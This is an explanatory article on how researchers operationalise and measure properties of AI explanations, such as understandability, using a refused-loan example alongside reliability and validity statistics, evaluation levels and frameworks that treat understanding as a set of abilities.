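# Can the properties of AI explanations be measured? Turning understandability, actionability and affordance into observable tests

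## What does it take to measure a property of an explanation?

Explainable AI is the field that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system does. Much of modern AI consists of models fitted to large amounts of data, and even the makers of such a model may be unable to tell from its inner workings why it rejected a loan application or flagged a tumour. An explanation is information given to a person about why the system produced an output or how the system works. It may be a sentence, a chart, a set of similar cases or a piece of advice.

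Researchers want explanations to be understandable. They also want them to be actionable, meaning that a reader can use them to identify and take steps towards a goal. Some also want an explanation to make clear its affordances, the actions it makes possible for a particular person. A quality of this kind, stated in words, is a criterion. Researchers cannot measure a criterion such as understandability as directly as they can count words, so they choose something they can observe, such as a rating or a test score, and take it as a sign of the criterion. This observable sign is an indicator. The choice of an indicator, together with the procedure for collecting it, is an operationalisation.

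### A refused loan

Loans are a common example in this literature. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021) uses the case of Evan, who applies for $12,500 over 60 months at 17.5% interest. He has a credit rating of E on a scale from A to F, has worked for five years and earns $30,000. A credit-scoring model refuses him because of his income. The researchers tried other values in the model and found that an income above $42,000 would have reversed the decision with everything else unchanged.

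The bank could explain this to Evan in at least four ways. In the examples below, the $42,000 and the second job come from the study. The order of the inputs in the first example and the figures in the third are invented.

| Type | What it contains | Specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The inputs that counted for or against the decision, and how much | "Your income counted most against you, your credit rating came next, and your five years in work counted slightly in your favour." |
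| Counterfactual | A change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision | "If your income had been above $42,000, we would have approved your loan." |
| Prototype | A typical case with the same decision | "A typical applicant whom we refuse earns $29,000, has a credit rating of E and asks for $13,000 over 60 months." |
| Directive | The different inputs needed, plus an action that leads there | "You need an income above $42,000 to get this loan, and a second job could take you there." |

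The names for these types of explanation vary. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier studies, calls the first type "input influence", the second "sensitivity-based", and explanations that present similar cases "case-based".

A counterfactual usually comes out of an optimisation. Write x for Evan's data, f for the model and y′ for the decision he wants. The program looks for the point c that minimises

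loss(f(c), y′) + d(x, c).

The first term penalises a c that fails to get the desired decision, and the second penalises a c that is far from Evan's actual situation. The distance d is commonly the sum of the differences on each input, each scaled by how much that input typically varies, so that dollars and years can be added together. A directive explanation adds a policy (π in the notation of Singh and colleagues), which is a plan of actions that leads from x to c.

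The counterfactual leaves that plan to the reader. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who is refused over a low account balance and has to work out for herself what behaviour would change the result. She assumes the advice will still hold when she is two years older, but a counterfactual alone doesn't justify that assumption. Prototypes have a different problem, because they may better suit someone other than the applicant. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) gives them to a loan officer, who compares the customer with earlier ones and their repayment records before making the final decision. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes the same software, shows the officer's screen for a customer called Robert, with the matching values highlighted. An officer may find this very clear, but Evan, who doesn't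 know the past customers, may not know what to do with it.

### From a word to a score

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this problem to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. Their argument is about fairness, but it also applies to explanations. Socioeconomic status, for example, is an unobservable construct. Researchers can only infer it from things such as income, education and occupation, using a measurement model that states how the construct relates to what they can observe. The simplest model sets status equal to income, which is easy to use but gives a wealthy artist with low earnings too low a status. Jacobs and Wallach argue that every measurement contains an assumption of this sort, and that people who forget it start to treat the indicator as though it were the construct.

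Even height needs a model. If h is a person's true height, the nth measurement is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where εₙ is the error. When the errors scatter around zero, averaging many measurements brings the result close to h. But Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, men more often and by more. Averaging does nothing about that. Now put understandability in place of height and a reader's rating in place of the ruler. If readers tend to be generous to any explanation put in front of them, a larger sample yields a more precise wrong answer.

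*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, divides measurement into stages. The first is the background concept, which is everything people might mean by "understandable". From this the researcher chooses an explicit definition, such as how easily a first-time applicant can grasp, from the explanation alone, why the model refused the loan. The definition leads to indicators, the indicators to an instrument such as a questionnaire or a marking scheme, and applying the instrument produces scores. *Position* keeps the stages separate because disputes about the definition need different people from disputes about the instrument. A debt adviser, for example, might object that the definition above ignores what the applicant should do next. She can make that objection without knowing anything about rating scales, but only if someone has written the definition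 down.

### Four indicators of "understandable"

With the definition fixed, there are still several things to record, and they need not put the four specimens in the same order.

The easiest measure to collect is a rating. For *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), people recruited online rated counterfactuals for credit decisions by answering "Is the provided explanation understandable?" on a four-point scale. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 42 people to imagine themselves as loan applicants and rate the statement "The information is clear and easy to understand" for three of the four types of explanation. Counterfactuals and directives did not differ detectably, and both were rated higher than prototypes. Feature attributions were not included, so we can only guess how they would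 have been rated.

Ratings also depend on which other explanations the reader has seen. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how just people find automated decisions, such as those about loans. The style of explanation affected ratings mainly when the same person saw several styles. These ratings concern justice rather than clarity, but the same caution applies here, because a score from someone who has read only the counterfactual may not be comparable with one from someone who has read all four explanations.

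The second indicator is reading time. The counterfactual, at 13 words, should take by far the least time to read, and the attribution, at 22, should take the most. But reading time is ambiguous, because a fast reader may have understood the sentence at once or skipped it, and a slow reader may be stuck or working out the consequences.

The third is a prediction test called forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for a given input. If the input is an applicant just like Evan but with an income of $38,000, the counterfactual and the directive nearly reveal the answer, which is that the applicant is refused. The attribution shows only the direction of income's effect. If the applicant instead has Evan's income and a credit rating of B, the counterfactual is useless, while the attribution at least shows that the credit rating counted. The ranking of the explanations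 therefore depends on which question the researcher happens to ask.

The last test is a retelling. An evaluator asks Evan the next day to tell a friend why the bank refused him, and marks whether his account contains the reason. A reader of the directive might well report only that he should find a second job. A reader of the attribution has three facts to remember and will probably forget one, but what he remembers is likely to be a reason. On this test, the attribution could rank first and the directive last.

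Apart from the ratings, these orders are reasoned guesses, but measured results split in similar ways. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each decided on eight loan requests with various kinds of AI assistance. They found counterfactuals less understandable than other explanations, yet counterfactuals improved their decision accuracy. Part of that gain came from people following the AI when it was right, which they could do without understanding much, so the result doesn't prove that they misjudged their own understanding. Still, a designer would pick different explanations depending on whether they chose by understandability ratings or by decision accuracy.

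Two behavioural tests in the same study can also give different results. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices. While the AI's prediction was on the screen, people who also saw counterfactuals stated as ranges came closer to the true price than people who saw no explanation. When the researchers removed the prediction and explanation and asked what the AI would predict, no group did better than another. The paper treats both tasks as relevant to model understanding. The second seems closer to what "understanding" means, because a person can do well on the first by staying near the AI's prediction.

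### What the property belongs to

Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) defines a property as "a measurable characteristic of an explanation", but it can be unclear how much a measurement reflects the explanation and how much it reflects the person receiving it.

Length and correctness are properties of the explanation itself. Correctness is how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the model. If Evan's credit rating in fact hurt his application more than his income did, the specimen attribution is incorrect whoever reads it. A program can often score such properties as functional metrics, without participants. Understandability is a relation between the explanation and a kind of reader, so the prototype may be easy for the loan officer to understand and hard for Evan.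 Understanding is a state of Evan, which he may or may not reach after reading the explanation. His trust in the bank may also change, and he may look for a second job or apply again.

Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, propose a similar classification with different categories. They sort evaluation methods by whether they target the explanatory information, the understanding it produces, or the "desiderata" that understanding is supposed to serve, such as trust or better performance. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, uses only two groups, one for the explanation and one for its effects. Speith and Langer argue for more than two because an explanation can raise trust merely by making an output appear justified, which would look like a success in a study that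 measured only trust.

A high score on the prediction test shows that the reader understands something, but not that the explanation helped, since a former bank clerk might score as well without reading it. To measure the explanation's effect, the researcher needs a comparison group that saw no explanation or a different one.

### Would the score come out the same again?

Suppose the bank writes a questionnaire of five statements about its explanations, each rated from 1 to 5, and adds the answers into an understandability score. Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when it is repeated or when different raters use it. If the questionnaire is reliable, Evan should give the same explanation the same score next week. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.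 Teaching skill hardly changes that fast, so the measure was probably at fault. A repeat test is harder to interpret for explanations, because Evan has already read the text once and the second reading really is easier. Many researchers therefore check internal consistency instead, which is whether the answers to the five statements rise and fall together. They usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the answers move more closely together.

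Retellings need human markers, and there the worry is whether two markers agree. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who tick boxes at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 retellings shows a grasp of the refusal. Both mark yes on 60 and no on 20, and they disagree on the other 20, with each rater marking yes on ten of those. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater marked yes 70 times, so by chance they would both mark yes with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both mark no with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, for a chance agreement of 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. If the raters instead agree on 78 yeses and 2 noes, with the same 20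 disagreements, observed agreement is still 0.80. But each has now marked yes 88 times, so chance agreement rises to 0.79 and kappa falls to about 0.05. Readers can't distinguish these two cases if a study reports only "80% agreement".

### Would it be a score of the right thing?

Two raters can agree perfectly while both marking the wrong thing. A measure is valid to the extent that it captures the criterion it is named after. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity and insist that it is a matter of degree, which has to be argued for rather than ticked off. Four of the seven matter most for the bank's questionnaire.

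Content validity is the extent to which the five statements cover everything the bank means by "understandable" and nothing else. Five statements about plain wording would not measure whether Evan has grasped that $42,000 is a threshold.

A rating has convergent validity if applicants who give high scores also do well on another, already validated measure of the same thing. The condition "already validated" is easy to overlook. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave online workers rule-based explanations of what food or medicine to recommend to imaginary aliens, and varied the complexity of the explanations. When explanations contained more newly defined concepts, workers answered more slowly, in some cases by around 20 seconds, and gave worse ratings for ease of use. Complexity had no significant effect on accuracy. Ratings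 and times thus converged, but the paper notes that such workers earn more per hour when they finish faster, so both measures may partly reflect pay. Accuracy may have stayed flat because the instructions put accuracy first and speed second, which would lead workers to spend longer on difficult explanations rather than make more mistakes.

Discriminant validity is the extent to which a scale measures something different from related constructs, such as satisfaction or trust. Measures of two constructs should correlate only as far as the constructs themselves are related. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to use six scales to compare two formats for explaining why a system had classed a review as fake or genuine. The understandability scale was internally consistent, with an alpha of 0.88, but its estimated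 correlation was 0.99 with the satisfaction scale and 0.97 with the trust scale. A common test requires a scale's correlation with any other to stay below a measure of how closely its own items are related, here 0.84. The understandability scale failed this test, a problem its alpha alone would not have revealed. The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every answer. They kept the six scales but called differences between them provisional. Participants strongly preferred one format, which may have raised the correlations, and more evenly matched formats might separate the scales somewhat.

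A score has predictive validity if it forecasts something outside the questionnaire, such as whether Evan can name the income he needs. This is doubtful when ratings amount to general approval. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) work with a program that teaches chess concepts and argue that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness. If so, a bank that compares its explanation with no explanation will nearly always get a favorable result.

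### The three levels of evaluation

Most of this discussion started from a scheme that predates these studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers often judged whether a model was interpretable by something close to "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed sorting evaluations by who takes part and how real the task is.

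At the application-grounded level, real users carry out the real task. The bank would give explanations to applicants it has refused and follow what they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with how well a human-written explanation helps with the same task. For Evan, that explanation would be a letter from a loan officer.

The human-grounded level still tests people but simplifies the task. Volunteers imagine that they are Evan and do a proxy task in place of the real activity. They might choose the better of two explanations, do forward simulation, or do counterfactual simulation, which for Doshi-Velez and Kim means stating what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Nearly all the studies described so far are at this level.

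In functionally-grounded evaluation, a program computes a score as a proxy for quality, with no people involved. *Evaluation of Interpretability*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of decision trees, models that reach a result through a series of branching questions. If earlier work has shown that users understand such trees, a shallower tree can get a better score. The method depends on that earlier work. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once someone has validated the kind of model with human participants, and they wanted results from real tasks to shape the simplified tasks and the metrics.

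Few explainability papers report that validation. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers with keywords for explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested human involvement in an evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study of some form. A keyword search will miss some studies, and not every paper in the collection claims that ordinary people can use its explanations. But even if the true number were ten times higher, only about 7% of the papers would have tested their explanations on people.

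## Why do studies of the same criterion measure different things?

To test whether an explanation leads to understanding, researchers must first decide what counts as understanding, and they have mostly decided this afresh for each study. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, that tried to bring some order to the field. One speaker, Timo Speith, had been reviewing the schemes researchers use to classify evaluation methods. In his preliminary results, he had found nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications.

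Other reviews identify far fewer properties. Kim and colleagues reviewed 73 user studies in 2024 and identified 30 components of a meaningful explanation, according to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. That healthcare review examined 82 user studies with a framework that also began with 30 properties, then added, merged and split some of them. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* sorts the measures from 100 user studies into six dimensions.

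These counts measure different things. Speith's figure appears to include synonyms and overlapping terms, since he names both as difficulties. A reviewer who merges similar terms gets a shorter list, and Kim and colleagues shortened theirs further by sorting the 30 components into three groups. The number of names is therefore weak evidence of disorder. The questions researchers have used to measure a single criterion are better evidence.

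### What passes for understanding

Understanding is the property the healthcare reviewers found most often, in 33 of the 82 studies. Twelve of those 33 studies measured it in more than one sense, and 17 relied entirely on participants' own ratings. The reviewers classified all five items below under some form of understanding. One item mentions CORONET, a system that advises clinicians on the care of individual patients.

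| Item | What a favourable answer claims |
|---|---|
| "The barplot with feature contribution is easy to interpret" | The chart was easy to read |
| "Explanations are useful to understand the reason for the system's prediction" | The explanation helped to make sense of an output |
| "I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | The respondent could anticipate a new output |
| "I understand when and why CORONET may provide the wrong recommendation" | The respondent knows where the model is likely to fail |
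| "Was the AI system confusing or not confusing" | The system as a whole made sense |

Evan, the refused loan applicant, could agree with some of these and disagree with others without contradicting himself. Suppose the bank sends him the feature attribution, which shows that his income counted most against him. He may find it easy to read and feel that it explains the refusal, but not know whether the model would approve someone who earns $40,000.

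Morais and colleagues found such a gap in one of the reviewed studies, when they interviewed experts who had seen explanations of a system for diagnosing cancer. Most of the experts found the charts easy to interpret and could pick out the factors with major and minor influence, but they did not come to understand the model. The reviewers conclude that understanding an explanation cannot stand in for understanding the model behind it. A score for "understanding" is therefore ambiguous unless researchers specify which of the two they mean, although a single qualitative study can't show how common the gap is.

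The reviewers tried to avoid this ambiguity by seeking properties whose definitions did not overlap and classifying each question by its content, whatever the original researchers had called it. Even so, they listed "Explanations are easily understandable" as a measure of both understanding and cognitive load, the mental effort that a task takes. They filed another item, which describes a group of sentences as "clear, and as brief and orderly as possible", under size, structure and understanding. This is partly because the item combines three qualities. If a respondent disagrees with it, the researcher can't tell whether they found the text long, badly arranged or obscure.

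### Where the confusion comes from

Researchers sometimes use one word, such as "satisfaction", for several qualities. The healthcare reviewers define satisfaction as the fulfilment a user gets from the system, while Rong and colleagues, whose work they discuss, make it part of usability, along with usefulness and cognitive load. Löfström and colleagues define it as how well users feel they understand the system, its explanations and its interface. Under the healthcare review's definitions, a satisfaction score in Löfström's sense would measure understanding.

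A term can also change its meaning within one line of research. An earlier version of the healthcare framework defined "explanation power" as whether the reasons given make the user understand what the model considered. The reviewers redefined it as whether those reasons make the user accept the prediction, because many of the studies they read were about persuasion. Evan could accept a refusal he doesn't understand, or dispute one he does, so studies using the old and new definitions could rank the same two letters in opposite orders.

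Conversely, researchers also use several words for one quality. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) lists 17 terms that researchers often use interchangeably, among them "intelligibility", "comprehensibility", "interpretability" and "transparency". Many definitions are circular, such as the definition of something as explainable when we can interpret it. Sokol and Flach sort the terms into properties of a system, roles that information plays and actions that a reader performs, and treat understanding as the result. This classification usefully separates understandability from understanding, but it doesn't specify what to put in a test.

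Researchers also often fail to state what the person is supposed to understand. In his Dagstuhl talk, Speith recommended distinguishing the explanation, the output and the model. The seminar's own working definition of perceived understanding combines all three, covering how far users believe they understand "the model, its outputs, and the explanations". It is unclear what score Evan should get if he understands every word of his letter but nothing about how the bank's model treats other people.

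Researchers might have noticed these differences sooner if they had used each other's questions. Most of the healthcare studies used their own questionnaires, and almost none repeated a question from an earlier study. At Dagstuhl, Nava Tintarev also pointed out that the field has few replications. Two groups that never have to explain different results on the same question can report on "understanding" for years without noticing that they mean different things by it.

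Some of the variety is legitimate, though. A developer who has to repair a credit model needs to know more about it than Evan does, so it would make little sense to give both the same test. A shared concept of understanding has to allow for such differences in what people need to know.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

The most developed proposal comes from Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. They suggest describing a person's understanding of an AI system by what the person is able to do with regard to it. They don't offer this as a definition of what understanding really is. They want a working concept for the field, and they set four criteria for a useful one:

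1. It should draw on research in the disciplines involved, which range from computer science to law and philosophy.
2. It should be versatile enough to cover the different forms of understanding that different people need.
3. Researchers should be able to operationalise it, so it has to connect with behaviour that they can observe.
4. It should clarify how understanding contributes to the things people want from explanations, such as fairness or accountability.

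On the first criterion, Speith and colleagues find that several disciplines already describe understanding through abilities. Some philosophers say a person understands why something happened if she can explain it in her own words and draw conclusions about similar cases. Psychologists have asked people to explain how everyday objects work and found that these people had overestimated their understanding. Speith and colleagues derive six groups of abilities from this literature. The table lists them, with an invented test of each for the bank's credit model.

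| Ability | What the person can do | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Tell what a piece of information refers to | Say whether the letter reports a refusal or asks for more documents |
| Assessing | Judge whether an output or other aspect of the system is inadequate | Pick out the unreasonable refusals from a set of ten |
| Predicting | Anticipate what the system will do | Say whether the model would approve an applicant who earns $45,000 |
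| Intervening | Act on the system to reach a goal | Find a change to the application that turns a refusal into an approval |
| Explaining | Give causes, or describe how the parts work together | Tell a friend why the model refused the loan |
| Designing | Specify the parts of a system that meets given requirements | Write out a credit-scoring model with a required accuracy and standard of fairness |

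Researchers had used several such tests before anyone grouped them in this way. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed the explanation method LIME, asked participants to choose between equally accurate classifiers that relied on different strategies, which tests assessing. They also asked participants to find out why a classifier failed, which tests explaining, and to improve it, which tests intervening. Piltaver and colleagues asked participants to check parts of a decision tree (assessing), work out its output for a given input (predicting), and identify which values would have to change to alter the classification (intervening). Most studies assume that participants can recognise what they are looking at, and Speith and colleagues know of no study that has tested designing.

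Speith and colleagues arrange the abilities in a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom and designing at the top, because the higher ones tend to be more demanding. They acknowledge that someone may have a higher ability and lack a lower one, so the pyramid should not be read as a cumulative scale. For example, a developer might be able to explain exactly how the credit model arrived at a refusal but not know whether the refusal was sensible lending.

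The proposal seems most useful for the fourth criterion. Speith and colleagues give the example of April, whose job application is rejected by a company that uses an AI system to rank applicants. If she wants to do better next time, she needs to intervene, and a counterfactual could help her. If she suspects discrimination, she needs to assess the decision, and a feature attribution might serve her better because it could show which information led to the rejection. An auditor checking whether the system is fair overall needs to assess its statistics and predict whether its later outputs will remain fair. A developer correcting an unfair system needs to intervene on its inner workings. There may therefore be no single answer to which of two explanations gives Evan more understanding. One may be better for getting a loan and the other for contesting the refusal, and researchers can test both.

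The proposal also helps sort the questionnaire items from the healthcare review. The item about another patient tests predicting, and the one about CORONET's wrong recommendations roughly tests assessing. The item about whether a bar chart was easy to interpret is closest to recognising. The question of whether the system was confusing doesn't match any of the abilities, which suggests that it was too vague. Speith and colleagues would not accept any of these items as they stand, because they think self-reports cannot distinguish a sense of understanding from the ability itself.

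Speith and colleagues deliberately leave open which aspect of a system the abilities apply to, so a researcher still has to specify it. "Assessing", for example, might mean judging one refusal or judging whether the whole model treats applicants fairly, and the second is usually much harder.

Assessing is also harder to mark than predicting. A researcher can mark a prediction by running the model and comparing the answers, but to mark Evan's opinion that the refusal was unreasonable, she needs an independent standard of reasonable lending, and two experienced loan officers may not agree on one. Speith and colleagues note that basic background knowledge is sometimes enough to see that an output is wrong, so a comparison group that saw no explanation is especially necessary in a test of assessing.

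### Two other ways to divide understanding

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes only two types of understanding. Comprehension is knowing that something is the case, and enabledness is knowing how to do something. Both range from shallow to deep, and a person's comprehension can be deeper than their enabledness, or the reverse. Native speakers of English use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly but often can't explain their choice, so their enabledness is deep and their comprehension shallow. Someone who has studied hand spinning may know a lot about fibres and wheels but be unable to produce a stable thread.

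Buschmeier and colleagues illustrate their terms by applying the model to an invented case of a refused bank loan. A client who can interpret counterfactuals but knows little about lending enters her details on the bank's website and is refused. She asks what would have happened with a different income, loan amount or repayment period. The answers deepen her comprehension by showing her that the inputs may depend on one another, and that small changes to several of them may achieve more than a large change to one. As she tries more values, she also gets better at predicting the decision, which belongs to enabledness. Because the case is invented, it is not evidence that real clients learn this way.

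On the abilities account, the same client has become better at predicting and perhaps at explaining. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because Buschmeier and colleagues concede that comprehension can be observed only through abilities. A researcher who wants to measure comprehension alone still has to ask people to do something, such as summarise or answer questions.

Their model adds a way to grade an ability. They suggest giving people some tasks that closely resemble those in the explanation and others that differ from them. Success on only the first kind indicates shallow enabledness. After reading the counterfactual, Evan can say that the loan model would approve him with an income of $43,000. A tester might then ask him what would happen if he kept his present income and borrowed half as much, and the counterfactual gives him no basis for an answer. Speith and colleagues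 also hold that abilities come in degrees, but they give less guidance on how to measure the degree.

Stumpf and colleagues describe a scheme by Sanneman and Shah that has three levels of explanation. The levels come from research on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. At the level of perception, people learn what the system did, and at the level of comprehension, they learn why. At the level of projection, they learn what the system will do next, what it would do in a similar case, or what a different outcome would require. Evan's letter reaches the first level if it reports the refusal, the second if it mentions his income, and the third if it gives the $42,000 figure.

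These levels classify explanations by the information they provide, which is useful to someone writing one. Stumpf and colleagues suggest first analysing what information the person's task requires at each level, and later using an established test of situation awareness to check whether the person has it. But projection combines two abilities that Speith and colleagues separate, predicting and intervening. Predicting means working out the output from an input, and intervening means working out what changes would produce a desired output. A bank employee who has watched hundreds of decisions may be good at guessing who will be refused without knowing which entry on the form would have to change for an applicant to be accepted.

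The six abilities are probably the most useful of the three schemes for designing a test, since each ability is something a participant can do. But none of the schemes has ended the confusion over terms. "Comprehension" means "knowing why" in Sanneman and Shah's scheme and "knowing that" in Buschmeier's, and in a standard classification of learning goals "understanding" is only the second of six levels.

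### Right answers without understanding

Three years before Speith and colleagues published their account, Sokol and Flach argued that someone could pass such a test and still not understand. A person may, they argue, observe a transparent process and replicate it without understanding it. They refer to the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. They also give the example of a student who memorises the answers to a set of questions, passes the exam and then can't solve related problems. They conclude that studies should test more than whether people can complete a simple task.

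The objection applies to some of the tests described above. Suppose the bank shows Evan its credit model as a small decision tree and asks him for the model's decision on ten applicants. He can get all ten right by following the branches, and he would do just as well if the bank replaced "income" and "credit rating" with nonsense words. Piltaver and colleagues used a similar task, in which people work out a tree's output.

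Speith and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that a person could parrot an explanation or predict correctly by luck. They reply that parroting is not really explaining and a lucky guess is not really predicting. They think the test is at fault, and that researchers should ask participants to reformulate the explanation or to predict a range of counterfactual cases. Asking for several predictions deals well with luck. A person who tosses a coin to predict five loan decisions has about a 3% chance of getting them all right, and about a 0.1% chance with ten.

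Testing Evan on more cases won't reveal that he relies on his decision tree, because his method works for every applicant. The researcher would have to take the tree away or test another ability, for example by asking him which refusals look unreasonable. Evan's case is compatible with the abilities account, which doesn't treat any single ability as sufficient for understanding in general. Speith and colleagues say only that a person who understands some aspect of a system typically has one or several of the abilities. They also grant that, on a demanding philosophical view, even reliable measures of ability are "fallible proxies" for understanding.

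Their reply weakens the appeal of abilities, which was that researchers could observe them. If two people say the same words and only one of them is explaining, the difference must lie in something other than those words. A researcher can look for further behaviour that separates the two, such as their answers to a follow-up question, but someone may then find a way to parrot those answers too. In practice a study has to stop testing at some point, and where it should stop depends on what the understanding is for. A recipe may be enough for an applicant who only wants to know what income he needs, but not for an auditor who has to vouch for decisions the model hasn't made yet.

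Tests can also fail people who do understand. An applicant who writes in her second language may know exactly why the bank refused her but explain it clumsily. Speith and colleagues accept that explaining requires language, so a person might understand something without being able to explain it. They answer that a concept can be useful without fully capturing understanding, and that in many settings people have to communicate or act on what they understand anyway. This answer is fair for a loan officer whose job includes explaining refusals to customers, but much less fair for the applicant.

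Krishnan would rather drop the concept. She argues that researchers should directly address the goals for which people want to understand AI systems, such as fairness. For the bank's letters, this might mean counting how many refused applicants later get a loan. Speith and colleagues reply that researchers need a separate account of understanding to work out what explanations contribute to such goals. The loan example supports them, because the bank couldn't tell from a low count whether applicants misread the letter or understood it but had no way to earn another $12,000 a year.

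## Can understanding be measured by asking people whether they understand?

Speith and colleagues would not accept Evan's word that he understands his refusal, but many researchers rely on people's own ratings. The simplest method is to ask one question, such as how strongly Evan agrees with "I understand why the bank refused my loan". His answer would depend a lot on how he read that sentence, so psychologists usually write several statements about the same thing and combine the answers into a scale. They have a standard procedure for building these scales, and a few researchers have applied it to AI explanations.

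### How to build a scale

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) followed the procedure closely in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*. Their scale concerns features, a model's inputs, such as income or credit rating. Evan will probably learn more from a letter that gives his "income" as the reason than from one that gives his "character". A designer who knew in advance which features people find clear could build the model from those. The scale measures only perceived understanding. Rossberg and colleagues define a feature's understandability as the degree to which users think they grasp what it means and how it may relate to the outcome.

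Rossberg and colleagues first wrote the statements, or items, drawing on research into what users want to know and rewording items from older questionnaires. For example, "External support was required to understand the explanatory method" became "I require no support to understand the feature." They included near-duplicates so that they could later keep whichever version worked better. Six experts then reviewed the items and suggested others, five laypeople discussed them in two focus groups, and 89 people commented on the wording in a pilot study. This left 28 items. Some suit only numerical features, such as debt, or only categorical ones, such as type of degree, so the researchers made two scales, with 22 and 20 items.

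Next, 1,440 people each rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Rossberg and colleagues used half of this sample for an exploratory factor analysis. This method looks for a small number of unobserved dimensions, called factors, that would account for the way the answers rise and fall together. With two factors, the model for a person's answer to item i is

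xᵢ = λᵢ₁F₁ + λᵢ₂F₂ + εᵢ,

where F₁ and F₂ are the person's positions on the two factors and εᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that item. The loadings, λ, show how strongly the answer depends on each factor. An item with no loading above 0.32 reveals little about any factor, and this rule removed two numerical items. An item with two such loadings mixes the factors, which removed three categorical items. Most of the remaining deletions were a matter of judgement, as the researchers cut items that repeated others or didn't fit the theory. They ended up with eight numerical and nine categorical items, each set with two factors.

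They measured internal consistency with McDonald's omega, a relative of Cronbach's alpha that allows some items to reflect the factor more strongly than others. If each item loads on a single factor,

ω = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)].

The first numerical factor has five items with loadings of 0.69, 0.74, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.84. The square of their sum is 16.4 and the items' unexplained variance totals 1.7, so omega is 16.4 / (16.4 + 1.7), or about 0.91. The other omegas were similarly high. But two of the five items are "I know what this feature measures" and "I know what this feature represents". Nearly everyone will answer these alike, which raises omega whether or not they know anything about the feature.

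Rossberg and colleagues then checked the two-factor structure on the other half of the sample. Most measures of fit were good, but the root mean square error of approximation was 0.092 for the numerical scale, above the limit of 0.08. A chi-squared test also rejected both models, as it often does in large samples. Models with a single factor fitted far worse, so people's answers seem to reflect two different things.

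The first factor covers whether people know what a feature means and how it is measured. The second has three items, which ask whether the feature should be used to predict the outcome, whether it is important for the outcome and whether its influence is fair. A focus group participant had suggested asking about fairness, giving postcodes in mortgage decisions as an example. Rossberg and colleagues rejected the suggestion as unrelated to understanding, yet the final scale has a fairness item. Evan may know exactly what a postcode is and why a lender would use it, and still object. He would then score lower on understandability than an applicant who knows no more than he does but doesn't object. In the second half of the sample, the two numerical factors correlated at only 0.48, so combining them into a single score loses a lot of information.

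No one rated the same features again later, so it is unclear how stable the scores are. The study also did not test whether people who said they knew what "total cholesterol" measures could say what it is. Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no repeat test and that the scale captures self-reported understanding.

### What the scores can do

In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used the scale to collect ratings for the features in two datasets, one about phone customers who change provider and one about smokers. For each dataset, they trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five features that people had rated most understandable, chosen from a slightly larger pool of informative ones. In the smoking data, choosing the more understandable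 features replaced two blood-test values with age and weight. The two models for each dataset were about equally accurate.

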